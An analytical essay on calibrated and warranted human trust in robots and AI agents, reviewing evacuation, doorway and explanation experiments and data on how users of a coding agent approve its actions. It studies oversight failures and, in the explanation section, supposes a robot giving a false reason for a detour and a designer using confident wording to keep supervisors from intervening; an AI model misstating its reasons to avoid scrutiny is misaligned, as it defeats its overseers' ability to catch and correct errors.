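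| | Belief about robot A (actual: 95%) | Belief about robot B (actual: 60%) | Drop from A to B (actual: 35 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Supervisor 2 | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| Supervisor 3 | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

Supervisors 1 and 2 are both perfectly calibrated about robot A. If the hospital owned only that robot, nobody could tell the supervisors apart by comparing their beliefs with the robot's results. But suppose a technician installs robot B's old software on robot A. After a few detours go badly, supervisor 1 lowers her belief to 60%. Supervisor 2 still sees the blue line and still believes 95%, which is now 35 points too high. Her trust in robot A was never warranted, and she had been calibrated only by luck.

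Supervisor 3 underestimates the reliability of both robots, by 15 points and 10 points. But her trust is largely warranted, because she rates the less reliable robot 30 points lower than the other, close to the actual difference of 35. Her estimates are also easy to improve, since a colleague can tell her they are too low, whereas Supervisor 2 needs a different source of information.

Which supervisor makes the better decisions depends on how sure the hospital wants its staff to be before they allow a detour. If staff should allow one when they estimate at least a 70% chance of success, supervisor 3 lets robot A continue and stops robot B, as supervisor 1 does, while supervisor 2 lets both continue. If the hospital requires 90%, supervisor 3 wrongly stops robot A. Poor calibration does harm only when it puts a supervisor's estimate on the wrong side of the threshold, but a supervisor whose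 trust is unwarranted gets no warning when the robot's actual chance of success falls below it.

Lee and See draw calibration as a graph, with the system's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Supervisor 3's beliefs run roughly parallel to the diagonal and a little below it. Supervisor 2's beliefs form a flat line that crosses the diagonal at 95%, which happens to be robot A's capability.

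Calibration depends on whether a point is on the diagonal, while warrant depends on whether the person's line slopes upward. Warrant is similar to resolution but not the same. Suppose expensive robots have both better maps and better screens. A supervisor who looks only at screens will trust the better robots more, so her resolution will look good, but she won't notice if somebody puts an old map into one of the expensive robots. To test whether she would notice, someone has to change the robot's map and leave the screen alone.

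Many experiments that claim to study calibration come closer to testing warrant. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 studies and found that researchers most often compared people's trust in two systems and counted it as calibrated if people trusted the more reliable one more. Someone who thought the more reliable system was right 99% of the time and the less reliable one 90% of the time would pass this test, even if the less reliable one was right only 60% of the time. Correlations have the same weakness, because adding ten points to all of a person's estimates leaves the correlation unchanged. But since the researchers usually set the systems' reliability themselves, these comparisons do show whether trust responds to it.

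Other studies in the survey compared what people did with what they should ideally have done. In one, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could leave some to an automated aid. From the aid's reliability, the researchers could calculate that leaving it 18 images was too many and 10 too few. This comparison reveals over- and underreliance, but as Wischnewski and colleagues point out, a participant may hand over images just to save herself work.

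### What the average leaves out

A supervisor can be well calibrated about a robot in general and badly wrong about its departures. Suppose robot B has taken 1,000 actions. Of the 980 routine actions, 975 (99.5%) went well. Of the 20 departures, 12 (60%) went well. Overall, the robot succeeded in 987 of its 1,000 actions, or 98.7%.

A supervisor's 98.7% belief is perfectly calibrated across all the robot's actions. But she has little reason to consult it until the robot does something unexpected, like turning into the service passage, and then it is 38.7 points too high.

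Her trust also does badly on the causal test. If the robot's map became so bad that all 20 of its departures failed, its overall success rate would still be 975 out of 1,000, or 97.5%. If her belief follows the average, it would drop by 1.2 points, while the robot's success rate on departures would drop by 60. Her trust therefore lacks what Lee and See call specificity, because it is warranted for the robot's work as a whole but almost entirely unwarranted for its departures.

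The 12 successful departures may all have happened when the robot's map was up to date, and the 8 failures when it was out of date. A supervisor who gives every departure a 60% chance of success would then be perfectly calibrated about departures, but her estimate wouldn't help her decide which ones to stop. A colleague who checks the map's date could give the 12 successes a 100% chance and the 8 failures a 0% chance. She would also be calibrated, and she would know which departures to stop.

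### Certificates, brands and lucky outcomes

The causal definition is less clear when the supervisor has never seen the robot's results. Suppose she trusts it because a safety inspector certified it. Jacovi and colleagues accept an expert's opinion as a possible source of warranted trust. If the inspector would have refused to certify a worse robot, the supervisor's trust depends on the robot's ability through the certificate, even though she knows nothing about navigation. But if the vendor could have bought the certificate for any robot, her trust is no more warranted than trust based on a polished screen.

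The age of the certificate also matters. If the inspector came three years ago and the robot's sensors have deteriorated since, the supervisor's trust depends on what the robot could do at the time of that inspection. Changes in the robot won't affect her trust until the next one.

Jacovi and colleagues regard trust based on the developer as trust between people that happens to involve a machine. Since they define warrant only for trust in AI systems, they conclude that whether this trust is warranted is ill-defined. That conclusion seems hasty. Suppose the supervisor trusts the robot because its maker monitors every unit and recalls the faulty ones. If the robot developed a fault, the maker would send her a recall notice and her trust would fall. Her belief that the robot will keep its contract therefore depends on the robot's condition, much as it does with a good certificate. Whether the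 company deserves her trust in other ways is a separate question.

Wischnewski and colleagues count a system's reputation and human-like appearance as sources of unwarranted trust because neither makes the system more reliable. That reason would also rule out certificates, which don't make a robot more reliable either. A reputation is some evidence of reliability if reliability affects it, as when a maker's name would suffer if its robots got lost. A friendly face isn't evidence, because a designer can put one on any robot.

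A person's trust may also have several causes. Suppose a fourth supervisor looks at both the screen and the logs. Her trust in robot A is 95%, and it would fall to 85% if the robot became as bad as robot B. That is a drop of 10 points when the robot's reliability had fallen by 35, or only about 29% as much. Jacovi and colleagues define warrant as all or nothing, so her trust counts as warranted because it would change. But if any change is enough, the definition excludes very little. Even supervisor 2 would lose some trust if she saw robot B drive down a flight of stairs. The three-step test is more useful here because it measures how much trust would change.

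But the amount of change can mislead, because people can overreact. If the robot's reliability falls to 60% and a supervisor's belief falls from 95% to 20%, she has changed her mind far more than supervisor 1, but her belief is now 40 points too low. Wischnewski and colleagues cite a similar warning from Merritt and colleagues, who measured how strongly people's trust responded to changes in reliability and noted that very responsive people might be overreacting.

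Trust can even move in the opposite direction from trustworthiness. Suppose a robot shows an amber light and slows down whenever it is unsure of its route. A technician disables the check that triggers this, so the robot now continues at full speed even when it is unsure. The supervisors see fewer amber lights and trust it more. This meets the definition, which strictly requires only that a change in trustworthiness cause a change in trust, but it would be odd to call this trust warranted. A better definition would require trust to rise and fall with trustworthiness, by roughly the right amount.

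Sociologists often avoid these puzzles by counting trust between people as justified if the trusted person did not betray it. Jacovi and colleagues explain the appeal of this approach with the example of someone who is able and willing to keep a promise but catches a cold. It is hard to say whether that person was trustworthy, so it is simpler to look at what happened. They think machines don't raise this difficulty, because machines have no real intentions and their capabilities are well defined. The second reason applies better to a classifier than to a robot in a busy hospital, because what the robot can do depends on its surroundings, such as whether a porter has parked a trolley in front of the lift.

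Judging trust by its outcomes gives strange results. Supervisor 2's trust in robot B would be justified in 60% of the robot's departures, although she trusts it for the same bad reason every time. Supervisor 1's well-informed trust in robot A would be unjustified one time in twenty. The outcome is also known only after the medicine has arrived or gone missing, which is too late for a supervisor who has half a minute to decide.

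Philosophers often mean something different by warranted trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trust can be justified even when the person trusted is untrustworthy. The patients of Zholia Alemi, who worked as a psychiatrist without a medical qualification, are a plausible example. They could reasonably assume that somebody had checked her credentials. Their trust was not warranted in the causal sense, because it didn't come from any ability of hers to practise psychiatry. It wasn't calibrated either, but it is hard to blame them for it.

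### When nobody knows the right answer

Calibrating trust requires that someone can eventually find out whether the robot kept its contract. Benk and Sokol argue that researchers now apply calibration to many decisions where nobody can find this out. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in thick fog, with a thunderstorm on the way. An app recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head.

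The hiker was right to trust the app about the distance, but that doesn't show that taking the left path was a good decision. It might have been wiser to turn back or wait for the fog to clear. According to Benk and Sokol, calibration requires a known correct answer, and many decisions have none. It also requires a fixed standard for judging the advice, but an AI system may change what its user wants. Finally, it requires settled goals and options, but working them out is often the hardest part of the decision.

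Benk and Sokol distinguish between small and large worlds. A problem is small-world if a person can list everything that might happen and what would follow, even if she still has to find out some of the probabilities, and large-world if she can't make that list. The standard theory of rational choice, in which people weigh outcomes by their probabilities, applies only to small worlds. Benk and Sokol note that Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, thought it "ridiculous" to apply it beyond them.

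According to Benk and Sokol, Guo, Hullman and colleagues proposed in 2024 to measure reliance on AI with statistical decision theory. This framework compares what people do with the best possible decision, assuming that the value of each outcome is known and that people update their beliefs rationally. In 2025, Hullman, Kale and Hartline found that experiments on AI-assisted decisions often don't fully specify the decision problem. They concluded that studies without a decision-theoretic framework can describe what people do but can't rigorously judge whether they did well. Benk and Sokol agree that the problems are often underspecified, but they reject the framework as a remedy because it would exclude the ill-defined decisions that interest them most.

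Both sides are right about part of the hospital's problem. The robot's written contract sets a 12-minute limit and rules out isolation areas. People can check a clock and a log to see whether the robot kept those terms, so a belief about whether it keeps them can be calibrated. But the contract doesn't cover asking a visitor to hold a fire door. Unless some unwritten commitment applies, the robot neither keeps nor breaks the contract by asking, so the supervisor's belief has no probability to match.

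The hospital could add a term about visitors. Benk and Sokol criticize researchers for doing something similar when they turn a large-world problem into a small one to suit their methods. That criticism is fair when an experiment is supposed to represent real decisions, but it applies less to a hospital, which settles a real question when it decides how its robots may approach visitors. However, the hospital can do this only for actions it foresees.

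This objection weakens warrant a little less than it weakens calibration. Nobody may be able to say whether a robot has a 70% or an 80% chance of treating visitors considerately. But a robot that can no longer recognize a walking frame is clearly worse at treating them considerately, and the hospital can find out whether the supervisor would trust that robot less. This still requires some idea of what counts as considerate, but not an exact probability.

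Benk and Sokol want researchers to judge decisions by how people reached them, including whether they considered the right goals and a sensible way of choosing. They admit this will be hard to accept. Most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success, however well the hiker thought it through.

### How fast people change their minds

When there is a right level of trust, people can stay in line with it only by revising their beliefs as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule gives the rational size of each revision. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether people follow this rule by having 240 American adults work with one simulated AI assistant on three kinds of task. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a day trip and 90% when answering questions about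 pictures. Participants did not know these figures.

Each task had ten rounds. In each round, a participant either answered herself or let the assistant answer for her. She then saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

For this kind of evidence, Bayes' rule takes a simple form:

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n + t)

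The outcome is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong, and t counts the outcomes seen so far, including this one. The number n measures how firmly the person held her first belief, as if she had already seen that many rounds. If she starts at 50%, n is 10, and the assistant gets the first question right, her belief should rise by (1 − 0.5) / 11, or about 4.5 percentage points. To estimate n, the researchers asked participants beforehand what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer.

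Participants moved in the right direction but only 0.52 times as far as the rule required. In the example, they would move from 50% to about 52.4% instead of 54.5%. The estimate comes from fewer than half of the 7,200 rounds, because many participants' answers about their expected reactions failed the researchers' strictest checks. With looser checks and more of the data, the figure was between 0.47 and 0.49.

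The participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. A participant whose belief was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That may be too strict, since the assistant was the same throughout, and someone who has just watched it get seven out of ten grammar questions wrong has perhaps learned something about how well it was built.

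Even so, the carryover makes trust in the new task less warranted. If a developer improved the assistant's grammar, people would trust its travel plans more, even though the plans were no better. Some of the participants' trust didn't depend on the assistant. Before they saw any answers in a task, participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general inclination to trust automation rated the assistant's chance of being right about eight percentage points higher.

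Earlier studies suggest that the direction of the change matters too. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated a system that had slipped from perfect reliability to 80% as less reliable than one that had been at 80% all along. When a system improved, people did not give it full credit. The excessive drop in ratings after a decline seems to conflict with the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues found. A fall from perfection may be unusually noticeable, and the simulated assistant in the Biswas study was never perfect. All 96 studies were laboratory or online experiments, so it is unclear how much of this applies to someone who works with the same robot every day.

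Following Bayes' rule perfectly would not be enough if the supervisor lumped all the robot's actions together. Suppose she has counted robot B's 1,000 actions, puts its chance of success at 98.7%, and then sees one more departure fail. By the rule, she should lower her estimate by 0.987 / 1,001, or about a tenth of a percentage point. If she had counted only the 20 departures, she would have started at 60% and lowered her estimate by 0.6 / 21, or almost three percentage points.

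## Why do people keep trusting a machine that has behaved oddly?

In an experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology, everyone following a robot guide kept following it after it lost its way. Biswas and colleagues found that people revise their trust too little, but in the right direction, so at least some of the followers should have stopped.

### The guide that got lost before the fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, wanted to know whether people would follow a robot out of a burning building after seeing it make mistakes. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), volunteers, most of them college students, followed a brightly colored robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side to a conference room, where they filled in a survey about robots and read a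 magazine article. A hidden researcher was steering the robot, and nobody had told the volunteers to expect an emergency.

Wagner reports in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that the robot took 13 of the main experiment's 26 participants to the room efficiently and the other 13 by a roundabout route. On the roundabout route, it went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

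While the participants were reading with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up in red and pointing with white arms toward an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot, although they could have left through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

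The researchers then looked for an error bad enough to stop people from trusting the robot. They recruited 16 more volunteers for three small follow-up conditions. For several of them, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. In the harshest condition, with six participants, the robot made its mistake during the emergency, pointing people to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture in the way. Most of the six did not leave the way they had come in, and some went toward the dark room.

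Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, later reported that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood by it, as did all 13 who had seen no failure. The original paper, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, states that only errors during the emergency stopped anyone from following. The two who did neither were therefore presumably among the six whom the robot directed to the dark room, and the other four either followed it or waited beside it. In a real fire, waiting beside the robot could be as dangerous as following it.

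The result surprised the researchers because their simulations had suggested the opposite. In one online experiment, participants had to get a character out of a maze in time to survive, with or without a robot's help. After the robot failed once, the share who chose to follow it in the next round fell by half. If getting lost had also cut the following rate to 50% in the real hallway, the chance of all 13 people following would have been 0.5^13, or about 1 in 8,000.

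### Authority, hurry or a safe experiment

The Georgia Tech researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure that people were more willing to obey under time pressure. Its lit-up sign may have helped, since several participants said the words "Emergency Guide Robot" made it seem more legitimate. A later paper by Wagner, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), describes people in emergencies as tense, confused and pliable, and likely to react to a robot without considering how well it performs.

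Participants may also have felt safe. Some explained the smoke away as part of the experiment, while others saw and smelled it but did not think they were in immediate danger. Participants rated the scene low for realism. According to the original paper, they may also have followed the robot to be polite, or because they thought they had to in order to finish the study. If they saw no risk, Jacovi and colleagues would say the experiment measured reliance, not trust.

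Few participants noticed the exit sign, and many looked almost entirely at the robot. Wagner and colleagues concede that people who did not realize they had a choice may not have met the researchers' conditions for trust. Afterwards, 81% of participants said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but the researchers think participants inferred that trust from having followed it.

The followers in the main experiment were also not clearly foolish. The smoke was in the hallway they had come in by, the robot was pointing to a real exit, and a robot built for emergencies might well know where the fire was. Getting lost on the way to a conference room is a bad sign, but somebody could lower her estimate of the robot's reliability from 95% to 70% and still follow it if she had no better idea. Because a person either follows or doesn't, the experiment could not detect a drop of that size.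 In another version of the maze, where participants could lose a cash bonus but not a simulated life, people reported losing trust but often kept using the robot because they thought a poor guide was better than none.

This defense doesn't apply to the dark room, where participants could see that the advice was bad, though only six people faced that choice.

### Orange juice in the flower pot

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) found a similar gap between what people thought and what they did, without smoke or alarms. Participants interacted with a home companion robot that either worked correctly or made errors. The robot then asked them for odd favors, such as throwing away private letters or pouring orange juice into a flower pot.

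Participants who had seen the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were not substantially less likely to do what it asked. The request itself made a difference, particularly whether its effects could be undone, as they can when letters are thrown in a bin but not when juice is poured into soil.

This suggests that people considered the possible harm even though they made little use of what they knew about the robot. Being cautious about irreversible steps would be sensible if they had no idea why the robot asked them to pour out the juice, because it limits the damage from any misjudgment, but it doesn't help them tell a good robot from a bad one. A guest in somebody else's home, with a researcher in charge, may also assume that the people responsible have approved the request.

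Neither experiment isolates the effect of appearance. The experimenters varied the rescue robot's errors but gave it the same sign and arms for everyone. Salem and colleagues likewise varied the home robot's competence and its requests. The results show that people can behave the same way whether or not a machine makes errors. Showing that the sign or the robot's body caused this would require an experiment that changes the appearance and keeps the rest of the machine the same.

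### A box of cookies

Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, made that comparison at two Harvard dormitories. They put a small wheeled robot, controlled by a hidden operator, outside a locked door and had it ask passing students, "Would you let me in?" Signs at every entrance told residents not to let strangers in behind them, and less than a week before the study, an email had warned students about thieves who got in this way. The students were deciding whether to let a robot do what it asked, much like the hospital supervisor, and they and their neighbors would bear the risk.

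The robot was either plain or disguised as a courier for an invented company, Robot Grub. In disguise, it carried a clear box of cookies from a popular local shop, labeled with the company's name, and added, "I am making a delivery." In a third variant, the plain robot stood inside and asked to be let out. The researchers ran 72 trials with 108 people.

| Variant | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
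|---|---|---|
| Plain robot, asking to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot, asking to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Delivery robot, asking to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

For people on their own, the disguise raised the rate from 19% to 76%. Many who met the plain robot said they could not work out what it was for, while nearly everyone who met the disguised robot believed it was delivering cookies. So the disguise changed the robot's apparent purpose. The disguise combined a logo, a box of cookies and a spoken sentence, so we can't tell from the study which of them persuaded people, or whether the sentence alone would have been enough.

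Trust based on the disguise clearly fails the causal test, since anybody could put the box on any robot. When one student asked the robot whether it had a swipe card, it only repeated its request, and the group let it in.

Groups let even the plain robot in most of the time. Booth and colleagues suggest groupthink as an explanation, in which each person suppresses private doubts because the others seem comfortable. Some people had motives unrelated to the robot's trustworthiness, such as one who helped it only to share the video on Snapchat. The habit of holding doors for others may explain some of the remaining cases. Booth and colleagues cite a report on undercover agents who followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

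The best-known finding from the dormitories is that people who thought the robot might be a bomb often helped it anyway. They did so in 13 of the 15 trials (87%) in which somebody mentioned the possibility, compared with 29 of the other 57 (51%). Booth and colleagues report this difference as only a trend, and the interviews may have produced part of it. The researchers asked people who had helped the robot what concerns or hesitations they'd had, but asked people who had refused why they hadn't let it through. The first question invites people to list every worry, whereas a refuser who had also thought of a bomb might have said only that she didn't know what the robot was for. Still, 13 groups or individuals thought of a bomb and opened the door, perhaps because they assumed that campus security would deal with it.

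### Sounding sure and seeming human

The wording of an AI system's answers can also affect how much people trust it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person, participants were less confident in the engine and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" expressed the same doubt but had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

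In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations also made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. Human likeness matters too, at least in vehicles. Booth and colleagues describe an experiment by Waytz and colleagues in which people expected a self-driving car to perform more competently the more human features it had.

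People in all of these experiments were judging answers or a vehicle, so the results apply only loosely to an agent that has just done something unexpected. Still, a designer who wanted the hospital supervisor to leave the robot alone could apparently try giving it a friendly voice and a confident sentence about its detour.

### When people stop asking

Appearance most influences people who are new to a machine. The hospital supervisor has watched her robot for months and may hardly notice its screen any more, so her trust is more likely to come from habit.

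In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives an account of trust that fits her well. On his view, to trust something is to stop asking whether it will do its job. A climber who trusts her rope doesn't reconsider it at every move, which leaves her free to think about the rock. People can take this attitude to objects as well as to other people, and Nguyen thinks they can feel betrayed by objects too, which Baier would deny. He also thinks people need this attitude, because nobody has time to check everything they depend on. A person who stops questioning a tool can use it almost as if it were part of herself, but this makes her vulnerable because she is no longer checking whether it has gone wrong.

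Trust in Nguyen's sense means not questioning the robot, which is different from assigning a probability to its success. A supervisor who works out that the robot has a 76% chance of arriving on time is still questioning it, so she does not trust it in this sense. Another supervisor, who would say "about 76%" if asked but never thinks about it, does. Both may leave the robot alone, but only the first is likely to notice a reason to stop doing so.

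Human-factors researchers use the term "automation complacency" for watching an automated system too little because it usually works. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) summarizes some of the classic research. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers leave people to step in when a machine fails, but people get little chance to stay alert and practiced if it rarely does. In a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, an automated aid sometimes failed to warn its users about a problem. People with the aid missed 41% of these problems, compared with 3% for people without it.

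Inattention does not always come from trust, however. Between 1948 and 1950, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like device for rare irregularities, with no automated assistant to trust, and found that they detected far fewer after the first half hour. A bored supervisor may therefore miss a robot's odd behavior even if she distrusts the robot.

### What users of a coding agent approve

Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show habits forming on a much larger scale. The agent edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026 it asked permission before each of these actions by default, though users could turn on automatic approval.

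Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work from start to stop), compared with about 5% for new users.

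When the agent does ask for approval, people usually say yes. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the share of accepted prompts at 93%. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97% by August.

One explanation is that users have learned when to trust the agent. They check its first few dozen actions, find that it handles routine work well, and move from approving every step to watching for trouble. Anthropic interpreted the February data this way, seeing "a steady accumulation of trust" along with signs of active monitoring. Data from its own staff give this reading some support. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, as one would expect if their trust was warranted.

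The other explanation is that users have stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic leaned toward this explanation by August, when it wrote that such a high approval rate suggests many people click through reflexively. Its data on user settings also suggest this. About half of the active users of its command-line version had written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

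### Why the counts fit both readings

An approval rate can't show which of these readings is right unless we also know how many of the requests deserved approval. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user reads them all and rejects exactly those 30, while a careless user rejects 30 at random. Both approve 97% of requests, but the careless user catches only about one dangerous request on average and approves the other 29.

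Automatic approval is similarly ambiguous. It may reflect confidence in the agent, impatience with the prompts, or a user finally changing a default she never liked, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who had bad experiences with the agent may also have quit long before reaching 750 sessions, so the rise from 20% to 40% could partly reflect who stayed.

The interruptions look more informative, because interrupting requires some attention. They count against the most pessimistic explanation, that experienced users switch on automatic approval and stop watching. But the increase in interruptions doesn't show that anyone has become more vigilant. Users on automatic approval have to interrupt to stop a bad step, which users who approve each step can refuse when prompted. Suppose, with invented rates, that everyone interrupts 1% of turns when approving by hand and 21% on automatic, and that all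 sessions have the same number of turns. New users, who use automatic approval in 20% of sessions, would interrupt (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 21) = 5% of turns. Experienced users, who use it in 40%, would interrupt (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 21) = 9%. The whole increase would come from greater use of automatic approval, even if nobody watched more closely in either mode.

People also interrupt agents for reasons unrelated to catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted by cause, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more corrections whatever the user's experience.

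The deciding question is whether people refuse more often when the action is worse. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers who worked with the agent in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters put a clearly dangerous command in one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

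This is strong evidence for routine approval, at least among the testers. The decline over a session fits habit well, although testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. But 83% approved a dangerous command near the start, so most of the failure was there before the session could wear them down. They may have brought the habit from other software, or never learned to recognize a dangerous command. They also had little reason to care, because the code wasn't theirs, and people might guard their own projects better. Anthropic also published the result in support of a product change that removes most of the prompts.

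The same users are still willing to say no when they have a whole plan to consider. They reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though they may reject some plans just because they prefer another approach.

Since August 14, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have used "auto mode", in which a separate classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. The classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. Users in auto mode no longer click to approve actions out of habit, but they may get used to not questioning the classifier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

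### When a habit is warranted

If Nguyen is right that people can't question everything, the hospital supervisor isn't at fault just for trusting her robot out of habit. The important question is whether she would stop trusting it if it got worse.

Suppose she lets every detour go ahead without a thought, but afterwards checks the log of every tenth one. After 50 detours she has checked five. If the robot still keeps its contract on 95% of detours, she has a 23% chance of having found at least one failure. If a bad map has cut that rate to 60%, her chance rises to about 92% (1 − 0.6⁵). Her trust as a whole therefore still depends on how well the robot works, even though her individual decisions don't involve thinking about it.

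A supervisor who never checks may have formed her habit the same way, over months of good deliveries. Her trust was warranted while she was paying attention but became unwarranted at some point after she stopped, even if the robot never changed and she felt no difference.

Spot checks happen after the fact, so they suit actions that someone can still correct. They would have done little for a tester who had just approved a destructive command. In such cases the habit has to be broken before the action, so the action has to look different from routine ones. The hospital supervisor sees a dot leave the main corridor, which is enough to make her look up. But Anthropic's testers saw the dangerous command in the same kind of prompt as the dozens of harmless ones they had already approved.

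## Does the machine's own explanation justify trusting the departure?

Suppose the hospital robot displays a message as it turns off its usual route: "Main corridor blocked. Using service passage. Arrival in 11 minutes." The supervisor will probably feel better about leaving the robot alone. Whether she should depends on how the robot's software produced the message and how much of it she can check in half a minute.

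### Following the reasons and agreeing with them

Jacovi and colleagues call trust "intrinsic" when it comes from a system's observable reasoning. An explanation produces this trust only if the person understands the system's true reasoning and that reasoning matches what she already considers sound. They compare this to a patient trusting a doctor who cites studies. The patient doesn't have to understand the studies, as long as they are respectable and support what the doctor says.

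Understanding the machine's reasoning is not enough to justify trusting the departure. A layperson can easily follow a small decision tree, which reaches its answer through a short series of simple questions. But if the task requires expert knowledge, she doesn't know which questions the tree ought to ask, so following it gives her no intrinsic trust. An explanation can also be accurate and clear but irrelevant. The robot's battery level may have affected its choice of route, but knowing that doesn't help a supervisor who is worried about the isolation ward.

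A departure surprises the supervisor because it conflicts with her idea of how the task should go, and this makes agreement harder. But that idea includes both her standards and her factual beliefs. She wants the quickest permitted route, and she believes that the main corridor takes six minutes. The robot's message that the corridor is closed corrects her belief without changing her standard. Once she knows about the closure, she would choose the service passage herself.

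If the message read "Avoiding people", it would conflict with her standard, and she should trust the robot less. Jacovi and colleagues consider this a proper use of explanation, since people should distrust a system that can't keep its contract.

But their two conditions don't require the reasoning to start from true facts. If a smear on the sensor looks like an obstacle, "Main corridor blocked" accurately reports the information the robot's planner had, and the supervisor would accept it as a reason, even though the corridor is open.

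| Cause of the detour | Message | Is this the robot's real reason? | Would she accept the reason? | Is the detour sensible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cleaning crew has closed the corridor | Main corridor blocked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| There is a smear on the sensor | Main corridor blocked | Yes | Yes | No |
| A technician has set the robot to avoid people | Avoiding people | Yes | No | No |
| A technician has set the robot to avoid people | Main corridor blocked | No | Yes | No |

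The supervisor sees only the message, which is the same in three of the four cases.

### What an explanation does to trust

Experiments show that explanations of this kind affect trust. Lyons, Hamdan and Vo (2023), in *Explanations and trust*, showed 148 people online videos of a search-and-rescue robot that first followed its planned path and then left it. After each search, the robot and its human partner held a debriefing. After the departure, participants trusted the robot less, rated its ability, benevolence and integrity lower, and held it more responsible and the human less responsible. Of the four versions of the debriefing tested, trust fell least with those that explained the departure by citing the robot's awareness of its surroundings. This fits the idea that a good explanation supplies a missing fact. Lyons and colleagues also note that apologies, which much earlier research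 studied, may not suit a departure, because the robot may have done nothing wrong.

Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, ran a similar experiment with 82 participants. Trust fell when the robot left its planned path without an explanation, but stayed stable when it gave one.

*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports another experiment, in which 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, each player called the robot to a fire that needed both of them, and it didn't come for 30 seconds. Half the players saw only the message "I'm busy." The other half read that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. This was true in both groups, but no player could see it happening.

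| Average trust, from 1 to 10 | Before the refusal | Just after | At the end of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little at first, and its benefit appeared only later in the game, when the robot was helping again. That would be too late for the hospital supervisor, who has to decide during the drop. The benefit was also much smaller on a longer questionnaire that players answered before and after the game. Average scores fell from 70.6 to 64.2 without the explanation and from 72.2 to 66.4 with it. Webb and colleagues stress that only the decline without the explanation was statistically significant, but the two declines are almost the same size.

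The content of the reason also matters. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), 44 students followed a virtual partner, either a soldier or a four-legged robot, through an area with hidden explosives. On each of two missions, an explosive went off a few meters ahead without hurting anyone. After one explosion, the partner said its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive, and after the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route, despite the danger, because they were losing time.

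Ratings of the partner's ability recovered somewhat after either explanation. On a five-point scale, ratings of its benevolence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 after the sensor explanation but fell from 3.2 to 2.7 after the partner said it had taken the risk deliberately. Whether the partner was a soldier or a robot made no difference.

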